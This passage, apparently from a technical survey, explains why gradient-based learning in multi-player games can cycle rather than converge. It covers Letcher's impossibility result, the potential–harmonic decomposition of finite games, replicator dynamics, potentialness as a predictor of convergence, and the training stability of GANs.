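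With c = 1, the game fails the gradient and descent tests because training has a closed orbit. It passes the recovery test if returning to a cycle counts as recovery. After a disturbance, the players return to the same cycle, though perhaps at a different point on it.

The average test fails here. Reversing the signs of x and y reverses ξ, so the cycle is symmetric about the origin and the players' average position tends to the origin. The origin is a fixed point but not an equilibrium. When either player is at 0, the other's loss has a local maximum at 0, so the other would gain by moving. The game has no local Nash equilibrium.

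### No algorithm can guarantee convergence

A better algorithm solved the problem of circling players, but *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) proves that a better algorithm cannot solve this one in general. One of the games in the paper has the same ξ as the quartic game above. Its losses differ from the quartic game's only by dummy terms, which make the new losses add up to zero.

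Letcher proves that in that game, ten gradient-based methods almost surely stay bounded but never converge if their step sizes and related settings are small enough. The methods include simultaneous and alternating updates, extragradient and optimistic updates, consensus optimization and symplectic gradient adjustment. With larger settings, the methods can fail in other ways, such as by converging to the origin.

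The more general theorem covers algorithms that nobody has yet invented. It uses two definitions:

- An algorithm is reasonable if it stops only at fixed points of joint training and avoids strict maxima. A strict maximum is a fixed point at which S has only negative eigenvalues, so every player could lower its loss by moving. With suitable settings, the algorithm must reach such a point only from a set of starting points with zero volume.
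- An algorithm is global if its parameters stay bounded and converge from any starting point, with suitable settings, in every game that meets three conditions. The losses must be analytic (given by power series near each point), J must be invertible at every fixed point, and every loss must go to infinity as the parameters do, a property called coercivity.

Gradient descent on a single loss is global in this sense. Letcher proves that with two players, no algorithm can be both reasonable and global, by constructing a coercive game whose only fixed point is a strict maximum. In this game, an algorithm can diverge to infinite losses, converge to the maximum, stop at a point that isn't fixed, or keep moving within bounds forever. Each outcome violates the definition of either "reasonable" or "global". No such game exists with one player, because a coercive loss always has a minimum.

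Letcher's losses contain sixth powers and fractions, but the quartic game can serve the same purpose if we add y⁴ to the first loss and x⁴ to the second. These dummy terms make both losses coercive without changing either player's gradient, so coercivity is a weaker restriction than it looks.

Letcher cites a 2020 lemma by Balduzzi and others that every continuous dynamical system is joint training in some game, so some failures are inevitable. The theorem is more interesting because its counterexample belongs to a narrow class called smooth markets, in which the interaction between any two players is zero-sum. This class also includes generative adversarial networks and the quartic game with the added terms.

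Training can fail to converge even when the game has a good fixed point. Letcher alters the first counterexample inside a disc of radius below 0.1, making the origin a strict minimum and leaving the rest of the game unchanged. Any fixed, bounded and continuous distribution of starting points puts little probability on a small enough disc, so for a given reasonable algorithm, Letcher can choose a game in which training cycles or diverges with probability as close to 1 as desired.

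As a corollary, no reasonable algorithm that stays bounded in these games can have a measure of progress, which would act as an objective for training. Letcher defines such a measure as a continuous function, bounded below, that falls at every step unless the algorithm has stopped. The function would have to level off, so the parameters could accumulate only where the algorithm stops. The only possible stopping point is the strict maximum, which a reasonable algorithm avoids.

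Requiring a lower bound rules out −(x² + y²), for which simultaneous steps passed the descent test even though the players spiralled outward.

Letcher allows that cycling may be the "lesser evil" in a game with no satisfactory fixed point, and that perhaps a cycle should count as a solution in itself.

### Attracting cycles under noise

Networks usually train on random samples of data, so their gradients are noisy. For a single loss, noise helps training escape from saddles. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, ask whether it also helps in min-max problems, where one player lowers a function Φ(x, y) and the other raises it. They cover simultaneous, alternating, extragradient and optimistic updates, among others, under these conditions:

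- Step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Steps proportional to 1/n qualify.
- The noise averages to zero and has bounded variance.
- Φ and its gradient change at bounded rates, and far from the origin, joint training has no outward component.

Hsieh and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the noisy steps eventually follow continuous joint training as closely as we like over any fixed length of time. The parameters therefore converge to a set within which continuous training can return to any point if we allow arbitrarily small errors. For a single loss, such a set consists of points where the gradient is zero, but in a game it can be a cycle.

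Two further results make the cycles hard to avoid. If continuous training has an attractor, players that start close enough to it converge to it with a probability as near 1 as we like, provided that the steps are small enough. And players almost surely never converge to an unstable point or cycle, as long as the noise is bounded and acts in every direction. In the quartic game, noise thus pushes the players away from the origin, but only onto the limit cycle. (Its polynomial losses break the bounded-rate condition far out, but we can change them there without affecting the cycle.)

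One of their examples adds a tiny term to the bilinear game:

Φ = xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴), with a small positive ε.

During joint training, x² + y² changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). The players move almost in a circle, and on a circle of radius r the average of y² is r²/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8. These averages are equal when r² = 4/3, so there is an attracting cycle near that radius, however small ε is.

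Extragradient updates converge to the origin when Φ = xy, but here they cycle if the steps shrink. Near the origin, extragradient steps of size η pull the players inward at a rate of about η/2, while the added term pushes them outward at about ε/2. With ε = 0.01 and a constant step of 0.1, the pull is stronger, so players near the origin converge to it, even though the player controlling y is then at a local maximum of its loss. With shrinking steps, the pull weakens, and once η is below ε the push is stronger, so the advantage over simultaneous updates comes entirely from the step size.

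Hsieh and colleagues conclude that bilinear games may be a poor testbed. Games in which every path is a closed orbit are exceptional. Almost any small change to the losses breaks up the family of orbits, but an attracting cycle survives small changes.

Hsieh and colleagues' other main example has a stable fixed point near (0.08, 0.41), with an unstable cycle around it and an attracting cycle farther out. The unstable cycle repels players that approach from outside, so they are very unlikely to reach the fixed point. This point is not a local solution by Hsieh and colleagues' own definition, although they describe it as a desirable solution that training fails to reach. The loss of the player controlling y has a curvature of about −0.37 there, so that player could reduce that loss by moving. The point is stable only because of the rotation, like the origin in the earlier variant of the spiral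 game with loss −0.05y² − xy. The example still shows that noise can keep players away from a stable point, but it doesn't show that this point is worth reaching.

Averaging doesn't help either. In this example ξ is nonlinear, and the players' average position settles at a point that isn't a fixed point. Hsieh and colleagues also test several second-order methods and adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps automatically, and these fail on the same examples. Some of the adaptive methods tend towards points where the players' roles are reversed, with x at a maximum of Φ and y at a minimum. All of these examples have two parameters, and both papers leave open whether such cycles arise in networks of realistic size.

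## Matching pennies and other finite games with mixed strategies

With curved losses, S and A need not come from two separate games. But a finite game, where each player chooses one of a few actions, can always be split into component games. Economists usually describe finite games with payoffs, which players try to increase, so a loss is minus a payoff and training uses gradient ascent instead of descent.

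Suppose the row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player chooses Left or Right. The four outcomes are the corners of a square, and each side of the square is a switch by one player. The table lists the four switches in order around the square, with the gain to the player who makes each one.

| Switch | Player | Gain | Potential part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Top, Left) to (Bottom, Left) | Row | 3 | 2 | 1 |
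| (Bottom, Left) to (Bottom, Right) | Column | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (Bottom, Right) to (Top, Right) | Row | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| (Top, Right) to (Top, Left) | Column | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gains add up to 4, so the game fails Monderer and Shapley's closed-path test and has no exact potential. Dividing the 4 equally among the sides gives the harmonic part. The remaining gains, 2, 0, −2 and 0, add up to zero, so they are the changes in a potential φ, which is 2 when the row player chooses Bottom and 0 when the row player chooses Top.

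Each part is a game. In the potential part, the row player gains 2 by choosing Bottom, and the column player is indifferent. The harmonic part is matching pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Here the column player wins at (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right), and the winner takes ½ from the loser.

In matching pennies, the loser always wants to switch, so no outcome is an equilibrium. But the whole game has one at (Bottom, Right), where either player would lose 1 by switching. Bottom is better for the row player whatever the column player does, and Right is the column player's best answer to it. If we multiply the harmonic part by h, the gains from switching around the square become 2 + h, h, h − 2 and h. The equilibrium disappears only when h exceeds 2, which makes all four gains positive.

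### Splitting any finite game

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) does the same for any number of players and actions. It uses a graph whose nodes are the outcomes, with an edge between any two outcomes that differ in only one player's action. The gains from switching form a flow along the edges. The potential is the function whose differences fit this flow best by least squares, and the harmonic part is the remainder.

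A flow on a graph can also circulate around triangles, but the flow of a game never has a component of this kind. Triangles appear in the game's graph when a player has at least three actions, and the same player makes all three switches around a triangle. The gains from these switches are differences in a single payoff function, so they add up to zero.

Dummy terms do not affect a player's gain from switching strategies, and they make up the non-strategic part of a game. Candogan and colleagues prove that every finite game can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a potential game, a harmonic game and a non-strategic game, provided the first two contain no dummy terms.

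A game is harmonic if, at every outcome, the gains from all possible one-player switches add up to zero. At a pure equilibrium, where no player randomises, no switch has a positive gain. In a harmonic game, all the gains at such an equilibrium must therefore be zero, and almost no harmonic game has an outcome like this. But every harmonic game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where players choose probabilities for their actions. In one such equilibrium, every player chooses all its actions with equal probability.

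Some games are both harmonic and zero-sum, but neither class contains the other. If two players have equally many actions, a harmonic game without dummy terms is zero-sum. If one has two actions and the other has three, their payoffs are in proportions such as 3 to −2, so they do not sum to zero. Rock-paper-scissors is harmonic if all three contests have the same stakes. With unequal stakes it is still zero-sum, but it also has a potential part, so it is not harmonic.

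The split helps to locate approximate equilibria. If the payoffs of two games never differ by more than ε, no player at an equilibrium of one game could gain more than 2ε by switching strategies in the other game. In the worked example, removing the harmonic part changes each payoff by ½, so the bound is 1. (Bottom, Left) is an equilibrium of the game without that part, and in the full game the column player can gain exactly 1 by switching from Left.

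The non-strategic part affects how good the equilibria are for the players, but not which outcomes are equilibria. Candogan and colleagues show that in a game with at least one pure equilibrium, changing only this part can make the pure equilibria coincide with the Pareto optimal outcomes, those where no player can do better without another doing worse. As with the Cournot firms, we cannot tell from the players' incentives to move whether they are moving toward a good outcome.

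### Exponential weights

Let x be the probability of Bottom and y the probability of Right. A player using exponential weights adds up what each action would have earned so far, and plays each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total. This is a follow-the-regularized-leader rule, with a penalty based on entropy. In continuous time it gives the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which the probability xₐ of action a changes at the rate

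dxₐ/dt = xₐ × (payoff of a − the player's average payoff).

With two actions, this becomes x(1 − x) times the advantage of one action over the other. If the stakes in matching pennies are 1 instead of ½, the equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 4y), dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4x − 2).

The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant because the logarithm of x(1 − x) changes at the rate 2(1 − 2x)(1 − 2y) and the logarithm of y(1 − y) changes at the opposite rate. The players therefore follow closed orbits around (½, ½). From (0.8, 0.5), where the product is 0.04, they pass through (0.5, 0.8), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2) before returning. Close to the centre, the orbits are nearly the same as the circular orbits in the game with losses xy and −xy.

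Hofbauer studied conserved quantities of this kind in two-player games in 1996. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras later proved that the whole follow-the-regularized-leader family is recurrent in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. In discrete steps, exponential weights moves outward, toward the edges of the square. This follows from Bailey and Piliouras's argument about steps along a tangent, which applies because minus the logarithm of the product is a convex function of the accumulated payoffs.

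### A metric for probabilities

Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, show that the Euclidean metric is a poor fit for the replicator equation. Their example has one player, who earns 0 from action A and 1 from action B. The equation gives

dx_A/dt = −x_A x_B, dx_B/dt = x_B − x_B².

The derivative of the first rate with respect to x_B is −x_A, while the derivative of the second with respect to x_A is 0. Because these differ, the dynamics fail the gradient test even though there is only a single learner with a single objective.

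This example depends partly on using two numbers to describe one free probability. Written in terms of x_B alone, the equation has a single variable and is therefore a gradient. But the problem also arises when two players both receive the payoff xy. The rates are then x(1 − x)y and y(1 − y)x, and their cross derivatives, x(1 − x) and y(1 − y), generally differ.

The Shahshahani metric removes the mismatch. To get the squared length of a small change in a mixed strategy, it divides the square of each probability's change by that probability and adds the results. With two actions, played with probabilities x and 1 − x, a small change dx has squared length dx²/(x(1 − x)), so a change made at x = 0.01 is about five times as long as the same change made at x = 0.5. Steepest ascent under this metric multiplies the ordinary slope by x(1 − x), which gives the replicator equation.

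Each player therefore follows the steepest ascent of its own payoff under the Shahshahani metric. In a potential game, the players together follow the steepest ascent of the expected value of φ, a result that Legacci and colleagues credit to Kimura's maximum principle. This is better evidence of a common objective than the spiral's steepest descent under the earlier metric, because the Shahshahani metric depends only on the probabilities and is the same for every game, while the earlier metric was derived from the players' movement in one particular game.

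### Recurrence in harmonic games

Legacci and colleagues prove that the replicator equation has a conserved quantity in every harmonic game. One such quantity is the product of all the players' probabilities for all their actions:

1. The logarithm of an action's probability changes at a rate equal to the action's payoff minus the player's average payoff.
2. Adding these rates over all actions and players gives the total gain from all possible one-player switches, averaged over the outcomes that the mixed strategies produce.
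3. In a harmonic game this total is zero at every outcome, so the average is zero too.

Because the product stays constant, no probability can approach zero, and players who start with mixed strategies never settle on a pure outcome.

They also prove that a game is harmonic exactly when the replicator equation preserves volume under the Shahshahani metric. They find this surprising because harmonic games come from counting gains on a graph, while the volume comes from a learning rule. The set of mixed strategies has finite volume under this metric, so the overlap argument from the previous section implies recurrence. In the smallest cases, such as three players with two actions each, the orbits close exactly.

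The choice of volume matters. According to Legacci and colleagues, Flokas and others showed that exponential weights preserves ordinary volume in the space of accumulated payoffs in every game, including potential games. Preserving this volume is a weaker condition, because accumulated payoffs can grow without limit and the players need not return near their starting point.

*No-regret learning in harmonic games* proves recurrence for the other continuous follow-the-regularized-leader rules, as Legacci and colleagues had conjectured. It also shows that with an extrapolation step, as in extragradient or optimistic updates, players in a harmonic game converge to a Nash equilibrium from any starting point, as they did with the losses xy and −xy.

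### When a mixture settles

In the worked example with gains 3, 1, −1 and 1, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3 − 2y), dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

The factor 3 − 2y is at least 1, so x tends to 1 from any starting point inside the square, and y then converges too. The players settle at (Bottom, Right).

One could not predict this by splitting J into S and A. The slopes of the two payoffs, 3 − 2y and 2x − 1, give a J with rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), so S is zero and the game is Hamiltonian. If x and y could take any value, ordinary gradient training would circle the point (½, 3/2), where both slopes vanish. But y is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so this centre lies outside the square. The potential part, φ = 2x, is linear, so it contributes nothing to S, but it moves the centre of rotation from (½, ½) to (½, 3/2).

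A larger potential part does not always have this effect. If the gains around the square are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is again 4, so the harmonic part is the same, but the potential part is now 2.7, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.9. Every switch around the square is profitable, so the game has no pure equilibrium. The centre is at about (0.5, 0.97), inside the square, and the replicator equation conserves x(1 − x)y³⁷(1 − y), so the players follow closed orbits around the centre.

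### What the inner product decides

The inner product determines which flows are perpendicular, and therefore how a game splits into potential and harmonic parts. Candogan and colleagues give every switch the same weight, so each side of the square received an equal share of the 4. The game fixes this total, so weighting the squared errors in the least-squares fit changes only the shares, making each side's share inversely proportional to its weight.

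Suppose the gains are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first side has 1/37 of the weight of each other side. The harmonic part then equals the whole flow, and the potential part is zero. This change of weights turns a game with a large potential part into a purely harmonic one. No change of weights can turn either game into a potential game, because the gains would have to sum to zero.

A 2×2 game is harmonic under some positive weights exactly when its four gains all have the same sign. These are also the 2×2 games in which all replicator orbits around the mixed equilibrium are closed. No positive weights make the game with gains 3, 1, −1 and 1 harmonic, since one gain is negative and the others are positive.

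Legacci and colleagues cite several weighted decompositions. In their own result, equal weights correspond to the Shahshahani metric, and they say this correspondence fails for learning rules other than exponential weights. Decompositions on continuous parameters also begin with a choice of inner product. For example, Zhou and colleagues define two inner products for fields.

### Potentialness as a predictor

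Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, ask whether the size of the potential part predicts convergence. They define a game's potentialness as

P = ‖potential flow‖ / (‖potential flow‖ + ‖harmonic flow‖),

where the length of a flow is the square root of the sum of its squared gains, with equal weights. P is 1 for potential games and 0 for harmonic games. The game with gains 3, 1, −1 and 1 has P = √8/(√8 + 2), or about 0.59, and settles from every mixed start. The game with gains 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a potentialness of about 0.61 and never settles unless it starts at its equilibrium.

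Potentialness can therefore only be a statistical predictor. Bichler and colleagues first calculate it for some standard games:

| Game | Potentialness | Learning converged to a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | Yes |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.94 | Yes |
| Shapley game | 0.36 | No |
| Jordan game, with random parameters | 0 to 0.50 | No |
| Matching pennies | 0.00 | No |

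A game's potentialness can change with its payoffs. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. With the payoffs that Candogan and colleagues use, the gains add up to zero around the square, so the game's potentialness is 1 instead of 0.94. Players can also do badly in a game with high potentialness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they converge to an outcome that is worse for both than cooperation.

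The main experiment used a million games for each combination of player and action counts, with every payoff drawn independently between 0 and 1. Players learned through online mirror descent, a step-by-step form of exponential weights, on groups of games with similar potentialness. They had 2,000 updates to reach a point where none could improve its payoff by more than a relative 10⁻⁸.

Games with potentialness below 0.4 rarely converged, while those above 0.6 mostly did. Part of this pattern arises because the algorithm can converge only to a strict equilibrium, where any player who switches alone does worse, and such equilibria are more common at higher potentialness. To account for this, Bichler and colleagues separately analyzed games with at least one strict pure equilibrium. Among these games, convergence was still more likely at higher potentialness, from both uniform and random starting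 probabilities.

For 2×2 games, we can find the corresponding limits exactly. We scale the harmonic part to 1 on each side. A game then has no pure equilibrium exactly when every entry of the potential part is above −1. Since the entries add up to zero, the limiting case is 3, −1, −1 and −1, where potentialness P is 0.634. A game with a pure equilibrium has an entry of −1 or less, and the smallest such potential part is −1, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, where P is 0.366. A pure equilibrium therefore always exists when P is above 0.634 and never exists when P is below 0.366. Between these values, P alone does not determine whether one exists.

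Average potentialness falls as games grow, and individual games cluster more tightly around the average. This is because, with N players and many actions each, the harmonic part has about N − 1 times as many free parameters as the potential part. Random payoffs should therefore give a potentialness near 1/(1 + √(N − 1)), which is 0.5 for two players, 0.41 for three and 0.37 for four. But the chance that a large random game has a pure equilibrium tends to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, so a large game with low potentialness may still have one.

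Potentialness predicts the average chance of convergence across games much better than the chance for an individual game. In the runs with random starting probabilities, this chance varied widely among games with similar potentialness. The learning steps were large, starting at 8 and shrinking only to about 5.5 by the last update. With a payoff difference of ½, the first step multiplies the odds between two actions by about 55, so these runs are not close to the continuous replicator equation. Bichler and colleagues report similar results with smaller steps.

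### Auctions

The same study also covers auctions and contests, where payoffs are far from random. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins. This auction has very low potentialness and no pure equilibrium when bidders know each other's values, and learning does not converge. Learning does converge in first-price auctions, second-price auctions, and Tullock contests (where the chance of winning is proportional to spending), all of which have higher potentialness.

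To find where convergence begins, Bichler and colleagues mixed the potential and harmonic parts of each game in different proportions and tried 100 random starts for each mixture. Every game had a convergence threshold, which coincided with the appearance of a strict pure equilibrium. This threshold was lower for games with higher original potentialness, so a single cutoff, such as 0.6, does not carry over from random games to auctions.

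First-price and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts, so switching from one payment rule to the other changes only the potential and non-strategic parts. This suggests that the rule for who wins creates the strategic difficulty. Contests, where a slightly higher bid only slightly raises the chance of winning, have higher potentialness.

Allowing finer bids in the auction hardly changes its potentialness but can change its set of equilibria. A first-price auction with 21 possible bids has one strict equilibrium. With 20 possible bids, it also has a pure equilibrium that is not strict.

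Uncertainty about the other bidder's value also makes learning easier. The analysis covered two bidders with four possible bids and up to four possible private values, and allowed only strategies in which a bidder never bids less for a higher value. Potentialness rose with the number of values in every type of auction or contest. The all-pay auction gained a pure equilibrium with two or four values, and learning converged in those cases.

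### The four tests

For the continuous replicator equation, matching pennies and the game with gains 3, 1, −1 and 1 give these results.

| Test | Matching pennies | Gains 3, 1, −1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Fails under every metric | Fails under the Shahshahani metric, but passes under another one inside the square |
| Descent | Fails | Passes |
| Recovery | Fails | Passes |
| Average | Passes | Passes |

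Matching pennies fails the first three tests for the same reasons as continuous training with losses xy and −xy. The second game has no exact potential, but it has an ordinal one, which assigns the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 to (Top, Right), (Top, Left), (Bottom, Left) and (Bottom, Right). Around the square in that order, starting from (Top, Left), the potential changes by 1, 1, −3 and 1. These changes have the same signs as the gains of the player who moves.

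The expected value of this ordinal potential is 1 + x − y + 2xy, and it changes at the rate

x(1 − x)(3 − 2y)(1 + 2y) + y(1 − y)(2x − 1)².

This is positive everywhere except at the four corners, where the replicator equation leaves the strategies unchanged. The negative of the function passes the descent test, so the theorem of Bárta, Chill and Fašangová gives a metric inside the square for which the movement is steepest ascent on the original function. As with the spiral, this metric is not evidence that the players share this objective.

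The average test is less reliable in harmonic games with three or more players. A player's payoff depends on products of the others' probabilities, so the slopes are no longer linear and the players' average strategies need not form an equilibrium. Legacci and colleagues guarantee only that the frequencies of joint outcomes approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, where no player would gain by committing to one fixed action. This guarantee is weak because in some games the set includes play in which players use only actions that are always worse than an available alternative.

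## Neural networks trained against each other

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), both players are neural networks. The generator turns random noise into an artificial image. The discriminator gives each image a score D, and it trains to give artificial images high scores and real ones low scores. The generator trains to lower the scores of its own images. (Many descriptions reverse the sign of the score.) In the original version, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, the generator's loss is

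L = average of f(D(artificial image)) + average of f(−D(real image)),

and the discriminator's loss is −L, so the game is zero-sum. The function f(t) is −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which increases with t and has slope ½ at t = 0.

### One parameter per network

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, introduce the Dirac-GAN, the two-parameter game that came up briefly in connection with finite steps. Every real "image" is the number 0, the generator always produces the number θ, and the discriminator gives a number x the score ψx. Apart from a constant, the losses are f(ψθ) and −f(ψθ), so

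ξ = (ψf′(ψθ), −θf′(ψθ)).

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator gives every number the same score. Training in continuous time never reaches it from any other starting point, because θ² + ψ² stays constant.

The players circle much as they do with the losses xy and −xy. The discriminator's slope ψ keeps rising as long as θ is positive, so it is largest when the generator reaches the data, and the generator overshoots. Near the origin, each circuit takes about 12.6 units of time.

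At the origin, J has rows (0, ½) and (−½, 0), so S is zero and the eigenvalues of J are ±½i. Away from the origin, S has diagonal entries ψ²f″ and −θ²f″, which are generally not zero. The Dirac-GAN is therefore not a Hamiltonian game, and H varies along each circle.

The usual account of GANs gives the generator an objective. If the discriminator always made its best response, L would measure how much the artificial images differ from the real ones, and the generator would minimise this difference (a divergence). In the Dirac-GAN, for any θ other than 0, the discriminator can bring f(ψθ) arbitrarily close to 0, so the supremum of L is −log 2 however far θ is from the data. At θ = 0, L drops to −2 log 2. The divergence is therefore flat everywhere except at θ = 0, and it gives the generator no slope to follow. During training, the generator passes through θ = 0 twice in every circuit.

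In *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017), Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues also reject the view that GAN training consistently minimises a divergence. They propose studying training as regret minimisation instead.

### Adding a gradient penalty

A gradient penalty discourages the discriminator's score from changing steeply between similar images. In the Dirac-GAN, the slope of the score is ψ, so the penalty adds ½γψ² to the discriminator's loss, where γ sets its strength. At the origin, J now has rows (0, f′(0)) and (−f′(0), γ). This gives S = diag(0, γ), leaves A unchanged, and makes the eigenvalues

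γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²).

(Mescheder and colleagues use the opposite sign for the field, so their eigenvalues have negative real parts.)

Both parts of J are needed to bring the generator to the data. The S part is the gradient of the penalty ½γψ², so following it alone would flatten the discriminator and leave θ where it started. Following the A part alone would move the players in a circle. When the two are combined, the rotation turns an error in θ into a nonzero ψ, which the penalty then reduces.

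Half the squared distance from the equilibrium changes at the rate −γψ². This rate is negative unless ψ = 0, and ψ cannot stay at 0 unless θ is also 0. In continuous time, the players therefore converge to the equilibrium from any starting point.

The strength of the penalty matters. With f′(0) = ½, the results near the equilibrium are:

| γ | Eigenvalues of J | Long-run rate of approach |
|---|---|---|
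| 0 | ±0.5i | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 ± 0.50i | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5, twice | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.025 and 9.975 | 0.025 |

The spiral disappears once γ reaches 2|f′(0)|, which is 1 here, because the eigenvalues no longer have an imaginary part. A still has entries ½ and −½, as it does at every γ, although Mescheder and colleagues describe the field as locally free of rotation at this value. For γ above 1, training near the equilibrium is steepest descent on a single function under a suitable metric, but the players still have no exact potential.

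A strong penalty also gives the generator an approximate objective. With γ = 10, the discriminator quickly settles near its best response, ψ = θ/(2γ), and the generator then approximately follows gradient descent on θ²/(8γ). Unlike the unpenalised divergence, this function decreases toward the data everywhere. But it gets flatter as γ grows, so the generator moves more slowly.

Adding random noise to the images has the same effect near the equilibrium as penalizing the discriminator's slope. According to Mescheder and colleagues' formula, noise with variance σ² gives the same eigenvalues as a penalty with γ = σ²/2. Some other popular methods don't converge in this game, including WGAN-GP, whose penalty pushes the discriminator's slope toward 1 instead of 0. At the equilibrium, a slope of 1 would push the generator away from the data.

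For larger networks, Mescheder and colleagues prove only local convergence. The players must start close to an equilibrium and take small steps, the generator must be able to reproduce the data exactly, and the discriminator must be able to detect any small departure from the data. In their experiments, training without a penalty soon produced only a few kinds of image, while training with a penalty on real images remained stable even for all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

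### Measuring rotation in trained networks

The Dirac-GAN matters more because larger networks also rotate. In *The Numerics of GANs*, an earlier paper, the same three people (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) studied a case of intermediate size. They trained a generator to reproduce eight narrow clusters of points around a circle, using two networks with four hidden layers of 16 units each. With simultaneous updates, the generator's output jumped between clusters and had not settled after 20,000 steps. With consensus optimization, which adds descent on H, it converged to the correct distribution.

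They then plotted the eigenvalues of the original game's J near the equilibrium and found that most were very close to the imaginary axis. This helps explain why simultaneous updates failed, since weak attraction and strong rotation require very small steps. However, they had reached this equilibrium using consensus optimization, so the plot does not show the eigenvalues at the points that ordinary training visited.

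A second experiment used small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The losses fluctuated wildly under alternating updates but stayed almost constant under consensus optimization. Yet image quality improved at about the same speed under both methods, as measured by the Inception score, which uses a separate classifier to judge images. Steadier losses therefore did not indicate faster progress. Letcher and colleagues likewise write that GAN losses are not useful guides to image quality.

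In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) asked whether rotation also occurs with realistic networks and data. They used two common GAN losses and three datasets: 10,000 numbers from a mixture of two Gaussians, the MNIST handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. They took the best-performing parameters from each run, checked that ξ was small there, and made two measurements.

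The first measurement was the angle between ξ and a straight line from the initial parameters to the best ones. With pure attraction, the cosine of this angle switches sign as the line passes the end point. Rotation adds a bump near the end point, because ξ there points partly across the line. Every GAN showed this bump. The second measurement was of the largest eigenvalues of J, which had large imaginary parts.

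A change of coordinates preserves the eigenvalues at a fixed point, so this rotation is not just a result of the units chosen for the parameters. But the optimisers used on the image datasets rescale the step for each parameter, so the eigenvalues of J describe the game more accurately than they describe the path training took.

Most of the end points appeared stable, in that all the measured eigenvalues of J had positive real parts. Berard and colleagues report that the unstable ones performed about as well as the stable ones. None of the end points was a local Nash equilibrium, because the generator was always at a saddle of its own loss. With one of the two losses on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was at a saddle too.

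The finding about Nash equilibria is stronger than the finding about stability. One clearly negative eigenvalue in the Hessian of a player's loss with respect to its own parameters rules out a local Nash equilibrium. Stability requires every eigenvalue of J to have a positive real part, but Berard and colleagues computed only the largest ones.

Because the generator ends at a saddle, the end points are also not stable in Letcher and colleagues' sense. Each player's own second derivatives form a diagonal block of S, so a negative eigenvalue in the generator's block gives S a negative eigenvalue too. Yet most of the end points seem to attract training, and all give good images. This weakens the practical case for looking only for stable fixed points, since Letcher and colleagues based that case partly on the images such points produce.

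Rotation can hold the players at such a point, as it did in the earlier variant of the spiral game. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which stays near the centre if the saddle turns fast enough. In their three-parameter example, the discriminator's movement turns a direction in which the generator's loss falls into one in which it rises. The eigenvalues of J are about 0.18 and 0.41 ± 3.27i, all with positive real parts, so the point attracts both players.

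### Testing symplectic gradient adjustment

Letcher and colleagues tested their algorithm, symplectic gradient adjustment, on two GAN problems. In the first, the data came from 16 Gaussian clusters arranged in a 4 × 4 grid, and the generator and discriminator each had six layers of 384 units. With ordinary simultaneous training, the generator covered only some of the clusters and later jumped from one to another. With the adjustment, it converged to all 16 within 8,000 iterations, and choosing the sign of λ as described earlier sped this up slightly. Consensus optimization did about as well.

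The second test used a single 75-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, so every eigenvalue of its covariance matrix was 1. The data had only one cluster, so the generator could not fail by missing others. The ordinary GAN still learned approximately the right spread in only one direction and almost no spread in the other 74. With the adjustment, the GAN learned approximately the right spread in all 75 directions, with eigenvalues between 0.6 and 1.5.

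These tests were small, with roughly 750,000 weights in each network in the first. Letcher and colleagues chose learning rates by looking at plots of the results after 8,000 iterations. Both tests used RMSProp, an adaptive optimiser like Adam, so the theorems about the plain algorithm don't apply directly. The results show that countering rotation can help on problems where ordinary training fails badly, but not that it helps with large image generators. Consensus optimization performed similarly in the first test, so that test cannot show an advantage from correcting only for A.

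### Adversarial training since 2025

By 2025, diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many steps, had replaced GANs in much of image generation. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue that GANs had fallen behind partly because they used outdated networks that relied on tricks. Their own GAN, R3GAN, combines a modern network with a loss meant to make those tricks unnecessary.

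The paired loss, f(D(artificial) − D(real)), compares each artificial image with a real one. With the original loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary, and can leave out whole categories of real images. The paired loss makes this harder, but it does not stop the rotation. In the Dirac-GAN, the real image has score 0, so the paired loss is still f(ψθ) and the players circle exactly as before. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the paired loss alone does not always converge.

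They therefore add two gradient penalties, R₁ on real images and R₂ on generated ones. They extend Mescheder and colleagues' argument to prove that, with either penalty alone, all eigenvalues of J at the equilibrium have positive real parts, so training that starts close to the equilibrium converges to it if the steps are small enough.

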